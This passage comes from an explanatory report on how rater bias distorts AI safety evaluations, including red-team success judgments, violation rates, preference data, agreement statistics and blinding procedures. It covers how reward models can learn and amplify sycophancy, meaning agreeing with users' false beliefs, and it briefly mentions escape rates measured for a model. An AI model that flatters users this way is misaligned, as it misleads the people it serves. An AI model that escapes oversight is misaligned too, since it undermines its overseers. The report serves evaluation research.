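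It therefore makes sense to ask participants and outsiders different questions.

| Question | Who is better placed to answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model do what the red-teamer was trying to make it do? | The red-teamer | An outsider may misread the request |
| Would the instructions it gave actually work? | An outside expert | The red-teamer may lack the knowledge and want the attack to count |
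| Did the reply break the developer's rules? | An outsider | The red-teamer may read the reply in the light of their plan |
| Was the answer clear, and did it solve the user's problem? | The user | An outsider can't see what happened next |
| Was the advice fair to the other people in the dispute? | An outsider who has heard both sides | The user has a side |
| Does the AI paper answer the question its authors were asked to pose? | The researchers who posed it | They know what an answer would require |
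| Is the paper good enough to publish? | Experts with no rival paper | The researchers may prefer their own method |

People's ratings of their own interactions can be biased. For example, a red-teamer may decide after an attack that whatever the model produced was what they had wanted. Ganguli and colleagues asked their workers to describe each attack before starting it, which makes it harder to redefine success later. An outside rater can also use the description to learn what the attacker intended.

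When participants and outsiders disagree, averaging their scores can hide the reason. Suppose a red-teamer scores an attack 4 out of 4 because the model supplied the recipe, and a chemist scores it 0 because the recipe wouldn't work. Both are right, but the average of 2 looks like a partly successful attack, even though the model complied fully and the output was useless. A developer that records the two judgments separately can see that the model's refusal training failed, and that a better-informed model might have caused real harm.

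## How does a small rating bias become a wrong conclusion?

If raters change about 4 in every 100 labels in favour of a new model, a developer can conclude that it breaks the rules nearly a third less often than the old one, even though the two are equally safe. The medical trials were about as sensitive, since changing 3% of the verdicts was typically enough to remove the bias.

### The recorded violation rate

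Sensitivity is the share of real violations that raters catch, and specificity is the share of acceptable transcripts that they pass. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and the raters have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. They catch 90 of the violations and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 acceptable transcripts (5%). They therefore record 135 violations, or 13.5%, when the true rate is 10%.

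If p is the true rate and q the recorded rate, then

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the violations raters catch, and the second is their false alarms. With these raters, the recorded rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in AI judges. Most outputs in a safety test are usually acceptable, so even careful raters can produce many false alarms.

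### Equal errors shrink a real difference

Now suppose the old model breaks the rules in 20% of transcripts and the new one in 10%, and the raters make the same kinds of error on both. They record 22% for the old model and 13.5% for the new one. The real difference of 10 points has shrunk to 8.5. Subtracting one model's formula from the other's shows why:

recorded difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

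Here the factor is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. As long as it is above zero, equal errors can hide an improvement but can't reverse it or create the appearance of one where none exists.

Even equal rating errors can badly distort a percentage change when violations are rare. If the true rates are 1% for the old model and 0.5% for the new one, the same raters record about 5.9% and 5.4%, because nearly everything they flag is a false alarm. The recorded rate falls by only 7%, although the true rate has halved. Simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* show a similar effect. Equal errors in detecting infections barely affected the estimated benefit of a vaccine when specificity was perfect, but lowering specificity to 0.99 made the vaccine look noticeably less effective in every scenario.

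Rating errors affect two models equally only if both are judged by the same standard. If the strictest raters get most of the new model's transcripts, it will look worse even though nobody is biased against it. Assigning transcripts to raters at random prevents this on average. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) adjusts for it afterwards by estimating each rater's severity.

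### Unequal errors create a difference from nothing

Differential error means raters make errors at different rates on the two models. Suppose both models break the rules in 10% of 1,000 transcripts, but the raters know which is which and believe the new one is safer. They give it the benefit of the doubt, so they miss more of its violations and raise fewer false alarms. The error rates below are hypothetical.

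| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 100 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Violations caught | 90 | 75 |
| False alarms | 45 | 18 |
| Recorded violation rate | 13.5% | 9.3% |
| Share of labels that are correct | 94.5% | 95.7% |

The recorded rate is 31% lower for the new model. A standard significance test gives a z of about 3, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand. The test correctly detects a difference in the labels, but it can't show whether the models or the raters caused it.

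An audit that checked only the share of correct labels would miss the bias, since the raters were slightly more accurate on the new model. Of the 42 labels that make up the gap, 27 are false alarms the raters avoided and 15 are violations they missed. Most of the bias therefore comes from correct labels, but the raters should have been just as reluctant to flag the old model.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a similar example for automated judges. Half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80% of the replies from each correctly. Yet it records success rates of 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistake on them. They also cite a real case in which automated judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this error with other models. Differential error can therefore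 arise without anyone wanting a particular result, and hiding the model's name would not have prevented the error with Claude 2.1.

The same leniency can hide an increase in how dangerous a model is. With the error rates in the table, the new model could break the rules in nearly 16% of transcripts, and raters would still record the same 13.5% as for the old one.

### More transcripts make the false result look firmer

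A developer that doubts the result might collect more transcripts. If the raters stay the same, this is what it would typically find:

| Transcripts per model | Recorded fall, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 | −4.6 to 13.0 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 1.4 to 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 4.2 | 3.3 to 5.1 | 9.3 |

The true fall is zero. With 100 transcripts, the confidence interval includes zero, so the developer would rightly draw no conclusion. With 10,000, the developer would be almost certain of an improvement that did not happen. A confidence interval accounts for random error from sampling transcripts, which shrinks as the sample grows, but it does not account for bias.

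Two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India show the same effect with real data. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that one typically had about 25,000 respondents and the other 2,700. Compared with official records, the larger survey's estimates were off by 37% on average and the smaller one's by 14%, yet the larger survey gave narrower intervals. The errors came from who answered the surveys rather than from biased ratings.

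### A lean in preference data

Preference data have no violation rate, so the calculation is different. Developers usually analyse them with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one over the other:

log-odds of choosing A = score of A − score of B

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. If the scores are equal, the log-odds are 0 and people choose each answer half the time.

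Suppose raters can see which company's model wrote each answer, and they favour one company. The simplest way to describe this bias is to add a constant to the log-odds whenever that company's answer is A. If raters choose the favoured company's answer 55% of the time when both answers are equally good, the constant is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. That is about 35 points on the Elo scale, which chess and some AI leaderboards use.

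The lean matters most in close contests. It would raise the win rate of an answer that would win 40% of the time without bias to about 45%, but would raise a 90% win rate only to just under 92%. Nobody can tell from the choices alone whether raters have a lean of 0.20 or the answers are really better by 0.20.

Bias in only some of the raters can still shift the overall result. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose preferences shift because distressing work has worn them down. If a fifth of the labels come from raters in that state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall share of choices for that kind of answer rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the log-odds. These figures are hypothetical, and the paper proposes ways to look for the effect but does not measure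 it. The same calculation applies if a fifth of raters recognise a model they like.

### How a reward model learns a lean without seeing the source

A reward model can learn raters' preference for a company even though it usually sees only the text of the answers. Models differ in writing style, and the reward model can learn to favour the style of that company's models.

Suppose the favoured company's model uses bulleted lists in 70% of its answers and the rival's in 20%. The answers are equally good and raters don't care about lists, but they choose the favoured company's answer 55% of the time. When only one answer in a pair has a list, it is the favoured company's about nine times out of ten, so the answer with the list wins 54% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices, with only the text as input, will learn to add about 0.16 to the score of any answer with a list, whichever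 company's model wrote it.

Training the main model on these scores can then enlarge the effect. Training penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the idealised version that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, an advantage of 0.16 multiplies the odds of producing a list by e^(0.16/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, a model that starts by using lists in half its answers ends up using them in 54%, which matches the raters' choices. If λ is 0.1, it ends up using them in 83%.

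Studies support parts of this route, but none of them traces a bias from the name on an answer through to a finished model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples used to train several reward models. When only one of two answers had a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have greatly exaggerated the preference for jargon, since they disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time on new pairs that differed mainly in jargon. These figures are not evidence that anyone favoured a source, because raters may simply have liked lists and technical terms.

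The source of a reward model's training data can affect its scores. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, a family of language models, favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on another collection did. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in video. One reward model overrated both of the systems whose videos it had seen in training and underrated both of the others, though with only four systems this would happen by chance one time in eight. The paper also found that, on three benchmarks, knowing only which two systems had made the videos was enough to predict 74% to 78% of people's choices. That alone doesn't indicate bias, since better systems should win more often.

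The last step, from reward to behaviour, has the best support. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that if raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and on average favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model will have the same bias. They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user held a false belief. For 30% to 40% of these questions, the reward models scored agreement above correction on average. When the highest-scoring of several generated answers was kept, agreement became more common on those questions as the number of answers grew, and less common on the rest. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they have not tested this.

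### Correcting the result with a blinded subset

A developer whose raters were unblinded can correct the original labels by having blinded raters re-rate a random sample of each model's transcripts. In the example with two equally safe models, the original raters flagged 9.3% of the new model's transcripts. Blinded raters who apply the usual standard would flag 13.5% of the sample. The 4.2-point gap estimates the bias, and adding it to 9.3% removes the apparent improvement.

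Both models then stand at 13.5%, which is a fair comparison but still not the true rate of 10%, because blind raters make mistakes too. To recover the true rate, the developer needs more reliable labels for the sample, for example from a panel of experts. It can use them to estimate the original raters' sensitivity and specificity, and then solve the earlier formula for p:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

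For the new model this gives (0.093 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.73, or 10%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for correcting AI judges against human labels.

The correction depends on several assumptions. The sample must be random, because if supervisors re-rate only the transcripts that look doubtful, they will find more bias than there is in the rest. The second set of raters must really be blind and follow the same rules as the first. The expert labels must be right, or at least much more accurate than the labels they correct.

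The developer must also estimate the error rates separately for each model. Estimating them only once, on the old model, would save money, but in the example it would turn the new model's 9.3% into 5.1%. The correction would then enlarge the error it was supposed to remove, and the developer would report that violations had halved.

An AI judge's errors can reverse the ranking of two models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a judge mark two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful, because the judge was hardly better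 than chance at marking Gemma's answers. Another method that also used separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making a weaker claim when they are low or clearly differ between models. Evaluators can at least state their assumptions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 hand-checked pairs to correct an AI model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and lists its assumption that error rates are constant throughout as a limitation.

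The warning from Hróbjartsson's team about small subsamples also applies here. If blind and unblinded raters' errors are unrelated, blindly re-rating 200 transcripts from each model would measure the 4.2-point bias with a margin of error of about 6 points. Re-rating 2,000 from each would reduce the margin to about 2 points. A test with only 1,000 transcripts per model therefore needs a full blind re-rating, and sampling makes sense mainly for much larger sets.

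Cancer researchers already use second readings of this kind, in which central reviewers reassess the outcomes that local doctors recorded. In unblinded trials, the local doctors' results were about 5% more favourable to the new drug, according to *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*. A second reading may add little when the local doctors are blinded. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* describes a double-blind trial in which the second reading changed the recorded progression date for 5 of 147 patients and moved the hazard ratio only from 0.39 to 0.40.

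## Can agreement between raters reveal bias?

High agreement between raters can't show that they are unbiased, because raters who share a bias agree with each other. Evaluators still often cite inter-rater reliability, which measures how consistently different raters label the same outputs, as evidence that their labels are sound. Some statistical models can identify a rater who is unusually harsh, or who is harsher on one AI model than on another, but they also can't detect a bias that every rater shares.

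### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same label. It makes no allowance for luck. Two raters who flip coins to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" will agree half the time. Several other measures therefore use this formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected measures of agreement equal 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. They differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

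Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two raters for chance, meaning how often they would match if each flagged their usual share of outputs at random. Fleiss's kappa, which was 0.32 for the red-teamers and their reviewers, extends the idea to larger groups in which every output gets the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It suits projects in which each rater sees only some of the outputs, and on an ordered scale it can treat scores of 1 and 5 as a worse mismatch than 4 and 5. The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 for data in which nearly every label is the same.

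### When violations are rare

Suppose two raters label the same 100 outputs:

| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 90 | 4 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 4 | 2 |

The two raters agree on 92% of the 100 outputs. Each rater called 94 outputs safe and 6 unsafe, so the chance agreement used to calculate kappa is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

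For AC1, chance agreement with two categories is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of outputs that raters call unsafe. Here it is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91. With more categories, chance agreement is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one, where p is each category's average share.

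On a popular scale by Landis and Koch, the first result is "fair" and the second is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted their cut-offs were arbitrary, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying them to AC1.

Kappa is low because violations are rare. When nearly all outputs are safe, two raters who pass nearly all of them will agree on most by chance, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. The next table shows the effect for two raters who each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and whose mistakes are unrelated.

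| True violation rate | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.23 | 0.89 |

The raters are equally skilled in every row, but kappa falls and AC1 rises as violations become rarer. If safety training works, kappa will therefore tend to be lower for the new model than for the old one. An evaluator who didn't know this might conclude that the raters had become careless.

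Statisticians call high agreement with a low kappa the kappa paradox. To avoid it, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) suggest in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* that AC1 might always be appropriate. This is risky advice for safety tests. If the two raters in the first example had each picked their six unsafe outputs at random, they would still have agreed on about 89 of the 100, and AC1 would have been about 0.87, while kappa would have been 0. The low kappa in the example also reflects a real problem, since both raters flagged only two of the ten outputs that either of them flagged.

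*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compared three AI judges. In one category, all three marked nearly every answer "false", so their percentage agreement was high. Kappa was low because they disagreed on which few answers were the exceptions.

One category can also dominate because raters fail to recognise the others. In Zec's study, three evaluators classified 57 medical trials by design and mostly chose the most common type, partly because they lacked the expertise to tell the rarer ones apart. In a safety test, two raters who know no chemistry might pass almost every dangerous procedure, and their percentage agreement and AC1 would both be high.

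### Raters who make the same mistake

Suppose that 20 of 100 outputs are violations, and that two raters flag the same ten and excuse the other ten. They agree on every output, so percentage agreement is 100% and kappa, alpha and AC1 all equal 1, but they have missed half of the violations. No agreement coefficient can detect this, because each is calculated only from the raters' labels, which are identical.

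Bias can raise agreement when raters share it. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are borderline, half from an old model and half from a new one, and raters agree on the other 60. Raters who don't know the source might disagree on about half of the borderline cases, which gives 80% agreement. If the same raters learn the source and all decide borderline cases in favour of the new model and against the old one, they will agree on all 100. A fall in agreement after blinding is therefore not evidence that the labels have got worse.

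Strict instructions can have a similar effect. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by level of violence. The researchers concentrated on getting their raters to agree, and succeeded. But their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

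### The direction of disagreements

The direction of two raters' disagreements can be more informative than their frequency. In the first example, each rater flagged four outputs that the other passed, so neither was stricter overall. McNemar's test checks whether one rater flagged more of the disputed outputs than chance would plausibly explain.

Kraus and Kroll applied the test to two automated filters meant to stop a workplace chatbot from answering controversial questions. The filters agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09. Of the 1,011 questions on which they differed, the second filter flagged 988 and the first flagged 23. The second was clearly stricter, but the test could not show which was right. Kraus and Kroll therefore asked 80 people about 50 of the disputed questions. They judged that most of the questions called for an opinion or a value judgement, which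 favoured the stricter filter.

In the medical trials, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and the bias came from disagreements that went more often in one direction than the other. An evaluator could compare a blinded and an unblinded rater in the same way, separately for each AI model.

### Estimating each rater's severity

With more than a few raters, comparing every pair becomes unwieldy. A many-facet Rasch model estimates all of their standards at once. It comes from educational testing, where a student's mark on an essay can depend on who reads it. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe, the log-odds that a rater gives an output one score rather than the score just below it are

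quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for that score

A criterion is a quality that raters score, such as accuracy, and it is difficult if outputs rarely score well on it. The threshold reflects how reluctant raters are to use a particular score. The model can separate a harsh rater from a poor output only if different raters score some of the same outputs. If only one rater sees a batch and scores everything in it low, nobody can tell whether the rater was harsh or the batch was bad.

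In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025) applied such a model to safety ratings from DICES, a public dataset of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. They used the ratings that 5 of the 123 raters gave to 100 of the conversations. Each rater had answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions, such as whether the conversation contained bias or misinformation.

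Pairs of raters gave the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time. Part of the reason, according to the Rasch model, was that some raters were more willing to report harm than others. The most and least willing were 2.49 units apart on the log-odds scale, so for the same question about the same conversation, the most willing rater's odds of choosing the next answer up, such as "unsure" rather than "no", were about 12 times the least willing rater's. Yet all five raters applied their own standards fairly consistently, so carelessness was probably not the main problem.

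These estimates are approximate because the model gives each conversation a single harmfulness score, and Niu's checks suggested that the six questions measured several different things. Niu and colleagues also warn against treating the differences as errors. The creators of DICES recruited raters of different genders and ethnicities to capture a range of views.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a Rasch model to re-rank AI systems. Their data came from an OpenAI project in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. T5, a model trained on existing news summaries, had the highest average score of the AI systems. After the Rasch model adjusted for how severe the raters were and how they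 used the scale, two systems trained on human preferences moved ahead of both T5 and the human writers.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems looked good only because lenient raters scored them, and others looked bad because harsh raters did. One reason to doubt this is that most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have marked down every system. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fit a separate model to each system, so the adjusted scores may not share a common scale. They describe their results as a proof of concept, and the results are better evidence that rankings can depend on the method of analysis than that the new ranking is correct.

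### Is a rater harsher on one model?

A rater whose severity changes with the condition can distort a comparison between AI systems. Specialists call this change differential rater functioning. To test for it, an analyst can add a term to the Rasch model for each pairing of rater and condition, and check whether any term differs clearly from zero. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried to include the AI system in their model but could not get usable estimates. When they fitted a separate model for each system, the same rater's severity varied between systems, though many of those estimates came from small samples.

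Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, ran tests of this kind on nine AI models that rated social media comments for hate speech. They compared the AI raters with a scale built from the labels of 11,143 people. Reversing the order of the survey questions made four of the nine significantly less likely to give hateful ratings. For one of them, the odds of moving up to the next rating fell by nearly half. All nine were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than the human scale predicted. The same method would work with "old model" and "new model" in place of the groups that comments target.

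But the method can't detect a bias that all the raters share. If they all favour the new model by the same amount, the Rasch model will score the new model's outputs higher by that amount and flag no rater as unusual.

A bias shared by most of the raters can be worse, because it can make the fair rater look biased. Suppose two raters are biased towards the new model by 0.6 on the log-odds scale and a third is unbiased. The average bias is 0.4. A standard analysis measures each rater against that average, so it overestimates the new model's quality by 0.4. It also estimates that the first two raters are biased towards the new model by only 0.2 and that the third is biased against it by 0.4. A manager who retrained the rater with the largest estimated bias would therefore retrain the only fair one.

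Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine AI raters had a lower threshold for calling comments hateful than the median human did. This shared lean showed up only because the raters were compared with a human scale. If they had been measured only against one another, some would have looked strict and others lenient, and the group as a whole would have looked normal. The nine also agreed well on most questions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 on the question about violence, even though the raters did not use its five answers as an ordered scale.

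The human scale is only a reference point, and the people who produced it may have had biases in common. To detect a bias that all raters share, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the group, such as outputs with established correct labels or blind labels for the same outputs.

### Experts who disagree on principle

Low agreement can also reflect different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists did not know which of four models had written each reply. They had a detailed scoring guide and had spent 90 minutes practising and comparing scores beforehand.

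The psychiatrists' agreement was poor on all eight qualities they rated. Jafari and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and by a common standard anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where a wrong label could do the most damage.

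Raters agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy. Their average scores were 2.13 and 3.82, and the mean of the two, about 3, reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

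Krippendorff's alpha can be negative simply because two raters use different parts of the scale, even if they don't rank the replies in opposite orders. Alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, others scored it low. This goes too far, because when the more generous psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 96% of cases, barely above the 92% for all replies.

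Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies and that more training would not remove it. This is convincing for boundaries, because the two standards are clear and account for the scores. The evidence is weaker for the other qualities. The interviews took place after the rating, so the psychiatrists may have described their reasoning as tidier than it had been. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so we don't know how often each would have disagreed with their own earlier score. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a high score for harm means more harm or less, so it is hard to tell whether the strictest psychiatrist was strict throughout.

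Hiding the models' names did not make the psychiatrists agree, and there is little reason to expect that it would. They knew that an AI system had written every reply, and Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that the psychiatrists' scores partly reflected their opinions on whether AI should be used for mental health support at all. Blinding can stop a rater from favouring one company's model, but it can't determine what a good reply to a suicidal person looks like. Developers have to decide that openly, or the standard will depend by default on which raters are chosen.

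A rater may think that more than one label is reasonable, but Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that most rating tasks force people to choose one. If two raters both think that a joke could fairly count as either toxic or harmless, and each picks a label at random, they will disagree half the time despite having the same opinion.

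Forced choices can also distort the testing of AI judges. In one toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked second to last. But when Guerdan and colleagues considered every label that people found reasonable, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% worse than Mistral Small. They suggest letting raters mark every label that could apply, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions on when to use it.

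### What to report with an agreement figure

An agreement figure is much more useful if the evaluator also publishes:

- the full table of counts, from which readers can calculate any coefficient they prefer, and the share of outputs that each rater flagged;
- separate figures for each condition, since raters may agree about the old model's outputs and not the new one's;
- separate figures for each quality or type of harm, as Jafari's team recommends, because a pooled figure can hide the one on which raters are hopelessly split;
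- the direction of the disagreements, and whether it differs between conditions;
- how many violations the raters caught among outputs whose correct labels were already known, which is the only item here that can expose a bias they all share;
- who the raters were, what standard they applied, and what they knew about the source and the purpose of the test;
- whether they worked independently.

Ratings can easily lose their independence when evaluators try to resolve disagreements. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, people first labelled conversations on their own. When their label differed from an AI judge's, they saw the judge's label and reasons and decided whether that label was acceptable. The paper reports these second verdicts separately and warns against treating them as independent agreement.

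A confidence interval for kappa also matters, especially when violations are rare. In the first example in this section, the 95% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.65. With only 100 outputs and a handful of flags, the raters' agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to fairly good.

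## How can a rating process be blinded in practice?

Raters who don't know which model wrote a transcript have little opportunity to favour that model, even by accident. Deleting the model's name isn't enough to blind them, because a file name, a colleague's remark or the wording of the transcript can also reveal the source.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of its model breaks the rules less often than the old one. It gives both versions the same 300 requests and hires six raters to label the resulting 600 transcripts "violation" or "acceptable".

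### Before anyone reads a transcript

The developer first writes down the rubric (the rules for choosing a label) and the analysis it will run on the labels. It decides how to count refusals and unfinished replies, and how large a fall in violations would count as an improvement. This prevents an analyst from picking the more flattering count later, as anyone could with AISI's two escape rates for Claude Mythos 5.2. Planning may also show that the test is too small. If raters flag about 13.5% of transcripts, the margin of error on the difference between two sets of 300 is about 5.5 percentage points, so the test would probably miss a smaller improvement.

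Researchers call this step preregistration. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science for organisations that test other companies' models, describes it as best practice. Under the guide, evaluators also approve a draft report of the results before they get access to the model. Preregistration makes the process somewhat less flexible, so the developer should first try out the rubric on spare transcripts and leave those out of the test. If the raters later find behaviour that nobody foresaw, the developer can still report it as an unplanned finding.

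Next, someone outside the rating team keeps the key, the list that links each transcript to its version. Forensic laboratories can divide their work in a similar way. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) describes a case manager who knows the whole background of an investigation and gives each examiner only what the analysis requires. A toxicologist can then test a sample without knowing why the police are suspicious.

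The key-holder should not label transcripts, settle disputes or have a stake in the release. This prevents accidental leaks and makes it harder for a colleague with a stake in the result to look up the answer. Some medical researchers have tried to discover allocations by holding sealed envelopes up to the light, and *Blinding in Clinical Trials* mentions others who compared pills or read restricted notes. A password-protected file that records every access is safer than an envelope. A small team may need to borrow a key-holder from another department.

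### What the raters see

The key-holder gives every transcript its own random code. Calling the versions "Model X" and "Model Y" would hide their names but still show raters which transcripts came from the same version. Raters who worked out the source of one transcript would then know the source of the other 599, and a rater annoyed by a few of X's answers might judge the rest more harshly.

The key-holder also removes file names, dates, response times and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model and often names it. Where the model names itself, the key-holder replaces the name with a neutral placeholder in both versions' transcripts, because a gap in the text could be a clue. These changes take time to make, and someone has to check them.

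Writing style is much harder to remove. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three formally blinded evaluators could still reliably distinguish ChatGPT's answers to questions about medicines from physicians' answers. Two versions of one model will often be harder to tell apart, but the developer should test whether its raters can do so.

Removing cues can also change the behaviour that raters are judging. If a user asks whether they are talking to a person, the rater needs to see how the model describes itself. If the system prompt forbids medical advice, the rater needs to see that instruction to tell whether the model broke it. The key-holder should therefore keep any instruction that the rubric depends on and remove only the names in it. If a transcript makes no sense without the identifying detail, the developer can label it separately and report it as unblinded. The developer should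 also clean finished transcripts rather than tell the model to hide its identity, because that instruction could affect the model's other behaviour.

The key-holder then shuffles the transcripts so that each rater reads transcripts from both versions in random order. If raters labelled the old version on Monday and the new one on Friday, any change in their standards during the week would look like a difference between the versions. Giving the two versions' replies to the same request to different raters also helps, because comparing them directly makes it easier to guess which is newer. The drawback is that one rater may be stricter than the other, and random assignment evens out such differences only on average.

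Finally, the key-holder mixes in some transcripts whose correct labels experts have already settled. These can expose a bias that all the raters share, but only if the raters can't recognise them. The crime laboratory in Houston, Texas, tests its analysts this way, and *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes how it disguises the test items. They go through the police property room with ordinary barcodes. The laboratory also had to ask a police officer to submit the requests for analysis, because analysts could see who had made them.

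### From first labels to the final count

Two raters label each transcript without seeing or discussing each other's labels, because otherwise the second rater may copy the first. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) describes a 2006 experiment in which fingerprint experts re-examined prints they had earlier matched to a suspect. This time the researchers supplied context suggesting that the prints did not match, and most of the experts reversed their decisions.

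Raters should not see automated grades either. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches. They thought a face looked more similar when they read that software had rated it a close match. The software's scores were random, so following them could not have made anyone more accurate.

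When two raters disagree, an adjudicator decides without knowing which model version produced the transcript or who gave which label, so a senior rater's opinion carries no extra weight. The adjudicator should also get some transcripts on which the raters agreed, without knowing which ones they are. An adjudicator who sees only disputes will expect every case to be borderline, and will never find the cases where both raters made the same mistake. The developer keeps the original labels, because the direction of the disagreements can reveal bias.

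The team locks the data only after the last decision, by saving a copy that nobody can change. The key-holder then gives the analyst the key. If managers saw early results and disliked them, they might ask for a recheck of the new version's violations but not its passes. That would bias the total in the new version's favour, much as Anthropic's selective follow-up could only lower its count.

The main drawback of waiting is that the developer gets no early results, but some findings need immediate action. If a transcript contains working instructions for a weapon, the rater should report it at once. The key-holder can then tell the security team which version produced it without telling the raters. Clinical trials have a similar rule for emergencies in which a doctor needs to know what a patient has taken.

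The table gives a rough idea of the labour, using made-up but plausible times and assuming that the raters disagree on a tenth of the transcripts.

| Task | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and checking transcripts | 600 | 1 | 10 |
| First labels | 600 | 4 | 40 |
| Second labels | 600 | 4 | 40 |
| Labels for 30 planted transcripts | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| Adjudicating 60 disputes and 60 agreed cases | 120 | 10 | 20 |

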